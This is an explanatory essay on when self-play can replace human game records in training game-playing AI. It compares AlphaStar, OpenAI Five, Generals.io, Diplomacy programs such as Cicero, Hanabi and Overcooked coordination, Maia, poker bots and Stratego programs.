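*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. Air units might be even better, but the program has to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and then learn to use them. Its first attempts waste resources that would have been more useful for ground units, so it loses more often and training steers it away from aircraft. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance before the new strategy improved its results.

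To illustrate with invented numbers, if the switch took only 20 unusual decisions and the program made each with a probability of 10%, it would make all 20 in one game out of 10^20.

AlphaGo Zero could test a neglected move by searching ahead, but AlphaStar had no tree search. Searching ahead requires a good model of what will happen next, which is hard to build when the opponent's army is hidden. The consequences of a decision also take longer to appear in StarCraft. As *Learning to Play* points out, an early choice of which units to build may matter only when the armies meet much later.

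### Three uses for 971,000 replays

Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays, which are recordings of every action in a game, from players in the top 22%.

The team first used the replays to train a starting policy, a network that predicted the human player's next action. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any self-play, the network ranked above 84% of human players.

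The replays also kept the program from drifting too far from human play. During self-play, AlphaStar received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating network. A standard penalty of this kind adds up the following quantity over all possible actions:

h × log(h / p)

Here h is the imitating network's probability for an action and p is the current program's. Suppose the imitating network starts building aircraft 5% of the time in some position. If the current program also does so 5% of the time, the penalty is zero. At 1% the penalty is 0.04, and at 0.1% it is 0.15. The program can still stop building aircraft if that wins enough games, but a few early failures are less likely to make it stop.

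The third use was to reward the program for following human plans. From each replay, the team recorded the build order, which was the first 20 buildings and units the player made, along with everything the player had produced by the end. In some training games, AlphaStar received one of these plans and earned extra reward for staying close to it. The team measured how closely it followed the build order by counting the changes needed to turn its list into the player's. If the plan called for aircraft, the program earned extra reward for building them, long before it could win with them. In its matches against people, AlphaStar had no plan to follow and chose its own strategy.

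### What happened without human data

Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of human data to measure the effect of each use. The table also includes two of the game's built-in opponents for comparison. A program that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Built-in opponent, Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, Elite | 603 |
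| Imitation only | 936 |
| Self-play after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human build orders | 1,540 |

The rating formula in the paper differs from the usual one for chess, so these gaps do not translate into the same expected scores.

Starting from a policy that imitated human play made the largest difference, 871 points. Without the penalty, self-play added only 84 points to imitation, and the penalty added another 380. Human data therefore mattered throughout training. A program that only started from human play could lose its variety of strategies before it learned to use them well.

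The experiment was much smaller than AlphaStar's main training run. It used one map, only games between two Protoss players, and at most 10^10 training steps. At the speed the team reports for the main run, 10^10 steps would take a little over two days, while the main run lasted 44 days. The program without human data might have caught up with more time, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, but its rating of 149 is little evidence that it was about to.

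The team also did not report a version that replaced the replays with another kind of help, such as easier starting positions. DeepMind wrote in its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that a system had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. That is a weaker claim than saying a system needs replays, because prior knowledge can take other forms.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

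StarCraft has another difficulty that human data alone did not solve. Some strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a simplified example, an early attack beats a player who spends everything on the economy, a strong defence beats the early attack, and the economic player outgrows the defender. A program that trains only against its latest version can learn these three strategies in turn and then start again, beating its predecessor each time without improving overall.

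One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the program trains against all its past versions equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of these versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. But the program wastes many games on old versions that it always beats.

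AlphaStar therefore played more often against the opponents that gave it trouble. It chose an opponent B with a probability proportional to:

(1 − w)^k

Here w is AlphaStar's chance of beating B, and k controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If k = 2 and AlphaStar beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games.

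The team also trained opponents whose only job was to find weaknesses. The resulting *league* had 12 programs in training:

- three main agents, one per race, which tried to beat everyone;
- three main exploiters, which looked for ways to beat the current main agents;
- six league exploiters, which looked for strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws, without trying to become the best players themselves. Saved copies of all 12 programs stayed in the league as opponents, and it had almost 900 players by the end. DeepMind often reset the exploiters to the network that imitated human play, so human games also supplied new strategies for the main agents to face.

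In the simplified setup, adding main exploiters raised AlphaStar's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points is large, but human data had added 1,391.

A rating can also miss the problem the league was meant to solve. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against difficult past versions. But Vinyals and colleagues also tracked each program's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, which averaged 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the mixture.

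### Strong, but not superhuman

In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's official European server, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once. It placed above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

The best human players were still better than AlphaStar. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents but could not beat the world's best player, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Its highest rating was 6,275, playing as Protoss, compared with about 6,335 for Dario Wünsch, a professional player who helped develop it. Dave Churchill, who studies game-playing AI, told the magazine that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

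The anonymous matches may even have made AlphaStar look stronger than it was, because opponents did not know who they were playing and could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not show how easily a person could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. A preliminary version had won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018, but with looser limits on its speed and its view of the map.

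### Has anyone managed without the replays?

Later work reduced the number of replays. *SCC* (Wang, Song et al., 2021) describes a StarCraft II program that started from 105,034 replays, about a ninth as many as AlphaStar. With the same training settings, networks trained to imitate either this collection or one of only 4,638 replays reached a peak win rate slightly above 70% against the built-in Elite opponent. The larger collection helped only when the network learned from more examples at a time. Training on about 17,000 games by stronger players helped more, raising the peak to around 85%.

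After self-play, SCC beat two professionals 2–0 each, though only on one map and with Terran on both sides. A few thousand human games may therefore be enough for a useful start, but Wang and colleagues did not test a version that started with none. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained a program only on recorded games, without self-play. The program won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's earlier network trained by imitation.

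*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) came closest to success without replays, using a different method. It gave AI coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file. The agents wrote a program, tested it and revised it. The finished program then played without further help from the AI model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs for matches against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. They won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. Programs written by Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 won none.

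Huang and Xiao supplied no replays, but language models learn from human writing, which may include plenty of advice about StarCraft. The game's built-in opponents are also a poor substitute for professionals. SCC won at least 96% of its games against the built-in opponent that cheats. No program trained without replays seems to have matched AlphaStar's results against people.

### Dota 2: rewards designed by people

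OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, used no human games. Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one character. Like StarCraft, it has hidden information and long games, but OpenAI dealt with the exploration problem through handcrafted rewards for intermediate achievements, such as destroying an enemy tower. These rewards gave the program feedback before it had discovered a whole winning strategy.

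Like replays of good players, these handcrafted rewards contain human knowledge, because they reflect a designer's judgement of what helps to win. The approach also needed a great deal of computation. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that OpenAI Five trained for more than ten months, and suggests that other teams used human data because learning purely by trial and error takes so much computation.

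In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, so it was arguably superhuman at the version of the game it played, which had simplified rules and only some of the heroes. Vinyals and colleagues note that the program also relied on hand-written code for some tasks and did not have to view the game through a camera as people do. Its success shows that replays were unnecessary for this restricted game, but not that the same method would have worked in full StarCraft. OpenAI Five also trained with its own teammates, so it avoided the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners that arises in Hanabi and Diplomacy.

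JueWu, a program for a similar team game, made more limited use of human data. Its developers used human games to work out which teams of heroes were evenly matched, so that self-play could begin with balanced games. The program did not imitate the players' actions.

### Generals.io: easier starting positions

In Generals.io, a simpler strategy game, a program has learned to play without replays or handcrafted rewards. Two players move armies across a grid in real time, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. An earlier program, zero v3, used expert replays and extra rewards to reach the top 25 on the public ranking. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the newer program from random play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost.

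At first this did not work on the full-sized game, because the bases start at least 17 steps apart and a random program almost never captures one. The team began instead with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart, where even random play sometimes wins. Each time the program won at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent, the team moved the bases further apart. After five stages, the program was training at the full distance.

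Training took seven days on four GPUs. The program led the public ranking for ten weeks in a row and beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. It won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, and its only loss came from a connection failure. It also did not need a league, because it trained only against its current version.

Straka and colleagues also tested handcrafted rewards, which gave an average advantage of 150 Elo points after one day of training and 90 after two. At least in this game, handcrafted rewards seem to speed up training more than they raise the final strength.

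Generals.io is much easier to explore than StarCraft. It has one kind of army, and its largest map gives the program fewer than 5,000 possible choices per turn, compared with 10^26 for AlphaStar. In StarCraft, putting the bases closer together might teach a program to attack early without teaching it to build aircraft. Still, Straka and colleagues show that an earlier program's use of human replays is weak evidence that the game requires them.

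### Mahjong and crazyhouse: used, but not shown to be necessary

In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles to complete a winning hand. At an average decision, the hidden tiles could be arranged in more than 10^48 ways that look the same to the player. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) first trained the networks of their program, Suphx, to imitate top human players on Tenhou, an online mahjong site. They then used self-play to improve the network that chooses discards.

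Human games also helped to divide the credit for a result among the rounds. A game has about 8 to 12 rounds, and the final ranking depends on the total score. The score for a single round can mislead, because a player who is far ahead may sensibly let someone else win the last one. Li and colleagues trained another network on human games to predict the final reward after each round, and used the change in this prediction as the round's reward:

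reward for round k = prediction after round k − prediction after round k − 1

If losing a round cheaply raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, the program gets +0.2 for a round it lost.

Suphx had a long-term rating of 8.74 dan on Tenhou, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players. This does not quite establish that it was superhuman, because 7.46 is an average and the best individuals may have been stronger. The comparison also leaves out the games these players played in a room closed to AI programs, where they spent most of their time. Self-play clearly improved on imitation, but every version the team tested had started from human games, so the experiments cannot show whether Suphx needed them.

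The case that human data was necessary is even weaker for crazyhouse, the chess variant that CrazyAra learned from human games alone, apparently to a superhuman level. Like chess, crazyhouse has perfect information, and a program can automatically check who won. AlphaZero also mastered shogi without human games, and shogi, like crazyhouse, lets captured pieces return to the board. Human games were probably an easy way to make CrazyAra strong, but not a necessary one.

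### Minecraft: a need that later disappeared

In Minecraft, players explore a world of blocks, collect materials and make tools. Finding a diamond takes a long series of steps. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe from the stone, find and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining, from 2022, learned from about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. After further training with reinforcement learning, it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe. The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when starting from a randomly initialized model. As in StarCraft, the experiment showed that this particular method needed human examples.

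A year later, a program called Dreamer collected diamonds without any human examples. It learned a model of the game from its own experience and practised inside that model, somewhat as MuZero searched with a model it had learned. Dreamer still had help from rewards for each new item on the way to a diamond, and from controls that made crafting simpler than it was with the mouse and keyboard that Video PreTraining used. Its goal was also easier than Video PreTraining's diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds and further crafting. Experienced players routinely collect diamonds and make diamond pickaxes, so neither program was superhuman.

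Dreamer learned to reach diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, although an earlier method had failed without them. AlphaStar's rating of 149 without human data could likewise be due to a limit of its method.

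## Why is self-play not enough when a program must cooperate with people?

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human examples helped programs explore. Cooperation with people raises a different problem, because partners often have several equally good ways to work together, and a program that trains only with itself can't learn which one people use.

### Why an equilibrium is safe in Go but not on the road

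In general, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria, (A, B) and (A′, B′), and let u be the first player's expected result. The second player wants u to be as low as possible. Then:

u(A, B) ≥ u(A′, B) ≥ u(A′, B′)

The left-hand inequality holds because A is a best reply to B, and the right-hand one because B′ is a best reply to A′. The same argument with the equilibria swapped gives:

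u(A′, B′) ≥ u(A, B′) ≥ u(A, B)

All four results must therefore be equal, which makes the equilibria *interchangeable*. A program that has learned A loses nothing if its opponent has learned B′ instead of B, and an opponent who plays something else can only do the same or worse. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that a program that reaches an equilibrium of such a game through self-play is safe against anyone, including people it has never met.

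Driving has no such guarantee. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets the number of points in the table.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Program keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Program keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left, and also for both to keep right. If the other driver keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q points on average and keeping right earns 1 − q. Suppose the program happens to keep left 55% of the time early in self-play. Keeping left then earns 0.55 and keeping right earns 0.45, so training strengthens the habit until both copies always keep left. Another run may start with a slight preference for the right and end with both copies always keeping right.

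A program that learns through self-play which side of the road to drive on may settle on left or right. Either way, it gets a perfect score with itself, and further training changes nothing. But if it has settled on left, it scores 0 among people who keep right.

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced this failure in a traffic simulation. Ten simulated drivers crossed a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another driver. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Drivers did well in their own group but worse in a group with the opposite habit.

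The researchers then gave the program a few observations of the group it would join, and rewarded it during self-play for making the observed actions more likely. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for it to learn which side of the road the group used. It learned how to drive through self-play, because twenty observations were far too few to teach it that by imitation alone.

The convention is harder to guess when there are more possibilities. In another of their tests, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so separately trained pairs are very unlikely to share a code.

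### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Players still gain only at one another's expense, but they need allies to make progress. The proof above covers only two players.

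*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained from random play on the "no-press" version of Diplomacy. Players in this version can't exchange messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders per turn.

DORA could handle that number. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, it scored 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of their games, which shows that DORA had not reached an exact equilibrium.

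In the full game, one program played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%. SearchBot was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

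The last two rows are the best evidence that conventions caused the problem. The two DORAs learned by the same method from different random starts, yet each did badly among copies of the other. If DORA had simply been a weak player, SearchBot should have done much better than 1.1% against it.

### A penalty for playing unlike people

A program can copy people's conventions by imitating them, but then it also copies their mistakes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise. They first trained a network to predict human moves, then had the program choose its policy to maximise:

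expected score − λ × Σ p(a) log(p(a) / h(a))

Here p(a) is the program's probability for an action and h(a) is the predicted human probability. λ sets how heavily the program is penalized for deviating from the human prediction. This penalty keeps the program's play compatible with that of its human partners, whereas AlphaStar's similar penalty mainly helped it explore.

If the expected score of each action is Q(a), the best policy makes p(a) proportional to:

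h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people support an ally's attack 90% of the time and make a surprising move 10% of the time. The program's estimated score is 0.20 for supporting the attack and 0.25 for the surprising move. If λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from human play, is 0.1, the program makes the surprising move 15% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it does so 94% of the time. A small advantage in score can therefore outweigh human habit only if the penalty is weak.

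Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this penalty into self-play to train Diplodocus. During planning, the program modeled the other players with a range of λ values, where low values left them nearly free of human habits and high values tied them closely to those habits. It chose its own moves with a low λ. This let it prepare for human-like partners without playing as weakly as a program that only imitated people.

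The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The table shows some of the 43 participants who played at least five games, ranked by Elo. The margins are one standard error.

| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
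| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| DORA, retrained | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA could beat top players one-on-one, but it was mediocre at a table with six people.

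Starting from human play was not enough either. In separate games among a mixture of programs, one that first imitated people and then learned from self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play, scored 15%. DORA scored 13%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The program that started with imitation also became worse at predicting human moves during self-play, so it seems to have drifted from the conventions it had learned.

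### Cicero and negotiation in language

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns. Self-play gives a program no reason to invent English, so human data was unavoidable here. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, describe Cicero, a program from Meta that could negotiate. It used human data in several ways:

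- A language model trained on internet text learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games.
- A network trained on human games predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation.
- Self-play taught Cicero to evaluate positions, with a penalty for departing from human play.

Before writing a message, Cicero planned a move for itself and one for the recipient. Its language model then wrote a message that fitted this plan, such as a request for support in Bulgaria. Filters removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

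In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who were not told which player was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points and came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Its score was about 1.8 times the 14.3% that each of the seven players would get from an equal split. The paper instead compares it with the opponents' average of 12.4%, which is the remaining 74.2% divided by six.

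The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have helped hide Cicero's occasional contradictions. The program considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage trust. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most of its games but concluded that people are still better at communication and persuasion. Much of Cicero's success may therefore have come from good tactics.

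Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later reported in *DipLLM* that they had surpassed Cicero by adapting a language model using 1.5% as much Diplomacy training data. But that model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, so their result still depended on human data.

### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give a limited number of hints about colours or numbers, and they share one score. Partners who agree on extra meanings for their hints can tell each other more than just a colour or number.

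In self-play, programs discover codes that human partners don't know. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. This is an efficient signal between two copies of the program, but a person would take it as information about colour. Programs trained separately can't read each other's codes either. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that Hanabi programs that score well together fail with such partners.

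Other-Play, a method from 2020, is one way to avoid private codes without human data. During training, it gives one partner a randomly relabelled version of the game, swapping parts that are equivalent under the rules, such as the colours in Hanabi. A code that depends on "red" then stops working, so the program has to find a strategy that doesn't rely on arbitrary labels.

In the driving example, if training swaps left and right for one driver half the time, a program that always keeps left averages only 0.5 points. If both drivers could also stop and take turns for 0.9 points each, Other-Play would choose that option because the swap doesn't affect it, and two separately trained programs would cooperate well. But the program would still have chosen the wrong convention for driving among people who keep right.

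If the rules of a driving game treat both sides of the road alike, a program cannot work out from them which side people drive on. Without human data, it must either avoid arbitrary conventions or learn its partner's habits during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) takes the second approach by letting programs see what their partners are paying attention to, so that both can settle on the same choice.

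Using human games is a more direct solution. Jacob and colleagues found that search with their penalty played Hanabi much better than imitation alone and predicted human moves at least as well. But in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still call smooth coordination with people an open challenge. They deliberately released only 3,079 human games to encourage methods that learn human conventions from little data.

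### Cooking with people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward, so one cook's mistake hurts both, whereas a Go player can only benefit from an opponent's mistake.

In one kitchen, a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the program stands at a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the program to serve the soup. But the person may pick up a dish instead. A program that has practised only with an efficient partner will also go for a dish, and nobody will fetch the onion.

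The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the data to train an imitation of a human player for the program to practise with, and the other half to train a second imitation as a test partner. Programs trained by self-play did extremely well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner. Programs that had practised with the first imitation did considerably better with the test partner.

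A program that had practised with the test partner scored much higher with it, so better cooperation was possible and human clumsiness can't explain the whole drop.

The program that had practised with an imitation of a human also did better with real people in most kitchens, although the advantage was smaller. The imitation predicted real people's actions poorly and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, but it was still a more useful practice partner than a perfect copy of the program.

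Other researchers trained the program with a varied group of programs instead of an imitation of a human. This works only if the habits of those partners include the ones people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program trained this way whose human partner wanted to make tomato soup. The program kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. All its practice partners were trained to get the highest score, so none of them favored tomatoes regardless of the score.

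More deliberate variety in training seems to help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four programs in one kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which had practised with partners following different conventions, beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, and the evidence is thin (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and reports better results than earlier methods.

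Human data may be unnecessary in Overcooked, because a program can practise most of the sensible ways to divide the work. Diplomacy has far more possible conventions. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that methods without human data had succeeded only in simplified settings and had not matched people in large cooperative games.

### Maia, a program that aims to play like people

Some programs aim to play like people. Maia, a chess program from 2020, is designed to predict the move a person of a given strength would choose, including mistakes. Its predictions can help a chess tutor find errors a student is likely to make. *Maia-2* (2024) describes the original Maia as a set of nine networks for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Its successor, Maia-2, uses one network for all levels.

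Self-play can't replace human games for predicting people's moves, because the rules of chess don't determine which blunder a player rated 1100 will make. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human games and, separately, on engine games. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of human moves in a test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The version trained on engine games made Leela Chess Zero more than 100 Elo points stronger.

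Looking ahead can still help a program predict people's moves, because people look ahead too. Jacob and colleagues found that the Maia network for players rated 1900 played hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitated. When they added a short tree search guided by the network, its accuracy in predicting those players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For players rated 1100, the best gain was only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because weaker players calculate less.

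Human moves also depend on factors outside the position, such as how much time a player has left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that takes the players' clocks into account. Its accuracy in predicting human moves was 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall, and 4.92 points higher when players were almost out of time. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage in those positions because it had not been trained on any with so little time left. But scrambling the time information given to the new network removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points, so most of its advantage under time pressure came from the clock data.

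## Which properties of a game let self-play replace human examples?

Go suits self-play in almost every respect. A computer can simulate it quickly and exactly, the rules decide who won, both players see the whole board, and a player can win without knowing human conventions. StarCraft and Diplomacy lack several of these properties, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Games that lack only one or two provide better evidence of which properties matter.

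### Cheap games and exact simulation

Self-play needs a huge number of games, so each one has to take very little compute. Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, played 163 million games in a week. Its developers wrote a simulator designed to make roughly 10 million board updates per second. Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator for Generals.io that runs at more than 40 million frames per second on a single GPU.

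An exact simulator also lets a program look ahead, but MuZero and Dreamer did this with learned models, without human examples. Every program described so far that reached the top level from random play played more games than a person could in a lifetime.

### An automatic check

In every game discussed here, the rules determine the result, so none of these games shows what happens without an automatic check of the result. The closest cases are tasks within games that the rules can't score, such as predicting human chess moves (Maia) and writing messages in Diplomacy (Cicero). Both programs needed human data for these tasks.

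### An equal opponent

Self-play always provides an opponent of equal strength. This matters because a game with a predictable result teaches little. If a program wins with probability w, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result is:

w(1 − w)

If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the variance of the result is 0.25 when the program wins half its games and about 0.01 when it wins one in a hundred. At the lower win rate, nearly all its games end in a loss, whatever moves it tries.

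Minecraft has no opponent, and Dreamer learned from rewards for collecting items instead. A program can also learn against a much stronger opponent if people arrange the training carefully. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a Go program from random weights to beat KataGo. At first it would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the team started it against an early version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever the new program won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search. The new program could learn even from lost games because it also predicted who would own each point on the board.

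### Random play that sometimes succeeds

A program that starts with random moves can learn from self-play only if it sometimes succeeds by chance. In poker this happens immediately, because every hand ends after a few decisions and somebody wins the chips. Where success is too rare, human replays can help, as they did with AlphaStar, but so can easier starting positions, as in Generals.io, or handcrafted rewards, as in Dota 2.

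### Poker and hidden cards

In Go, the value of a move depends on the position and on how the players continue. In poker it also depends on what a player would have done with different cards.

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and a player bets 1 more. The opponent can fold, or pay 1 chip to call. Calling gains 2 chips if the bet was a bluff and loses 1 if it was not. If a fraction b of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns on average:

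2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

At b = 1/3, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent, who therefore cannot exploit the player's betting. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and the player's strong hands win only the 1 chip already in the pot. The value of betting a strong hand therefore depends on how often the player bets a weak one. A good strategy has to mix its actions in the right proportions, which a search for a single best move does not provide.

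Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, dealt with this in two stages. Before the match, it computed a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified version of the game, detailed for the early betting rounds and approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached a later round, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for that part of the game that fitted the blueprint.

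The general method behind such blueprints is *counterfactual regret minimization*. The program simulates hands and calculates how much better each alternative action would have done. It then chooses actions with a large accumulated advantage, or regret, more often.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the size of the stakes.) The result was statistically significant at the 99.98% level, so it was very unlikely to be luck.

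Libratus did make some use of human play. Brown and Sandholm (2017) mention a module that added to its blueprint in response to its opponents' behaviour, though the program did not imitate them.

Their next program, Pluribus, which played six-player poker, is a cleaner example. Brown told Kotaku Australia that it "does not use any human gameplay data" and started by playing completely randomly. It played trillions of hands against itself over eight days. This took 12,400 core hours, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, or about 65 cores running continuously.

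In one test, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that the program won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Theory did not guarantee this success, because equilibria are interchangeable only in two-player zero-sum games. Self-play probably worked better here than in six-against-one Diplomacy because poker players are not allowed to form alliances, so Pluribus did not need to learn how people cooperate.

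### Stratego and far more hidden information

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego through self-play and used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that there were too many possible hidden arrangements for existing search methods. During training, a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy kept DeepNash from cycling through strategies that beat one another. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon website, so it reached expert level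 but was not clearly superhuman.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both networks learned from scratch, using the results of self-play games. Training penalised the move network for departing from random play, whereas AlphaStar and Diplodocus were penalised for departing from human play. Human examples can preserve variety, but random play did this well enough in Stratego.

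The team gradually weakened the penalty. Suppose two moves have estimated values of 0.5 and 0.3, and random play would choose them equally often. By the same formula as for Diplodocus, the best policy chooses the better move 73% of the time when the penalty's weight λ is 0.2, and more than 99.9% of the time when λ is 0.02. When the team weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became less varied, it stopped learning and it often became easy to exploit. The program remained weak when they weakened the penalty too slowly.

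Ataraxos also searches. A third network, trained on self-play games, estimates which hidden pieces the opponent has where. Before each move, the program:

1. uses this network to generate many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces;
2. tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 moves;
3. averages the estimated values of the resulting positions;
4. shifts its move probabilities towards the moves with better averages, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

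If attacking an unknown piece is worth +0.4 in 70% of the arrangements and −0.6 in the other 30%, the attack's average value is +0.1. The random choice at the end keeps the program hard to predict.

Over three weeks in 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses between games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship.

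Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). This was partly because Ataraxos learned better and needed only about a thirtieth as many self-play games. Hidden information had made self-play harder, but researchers overcame this with better methods, without needing human games.

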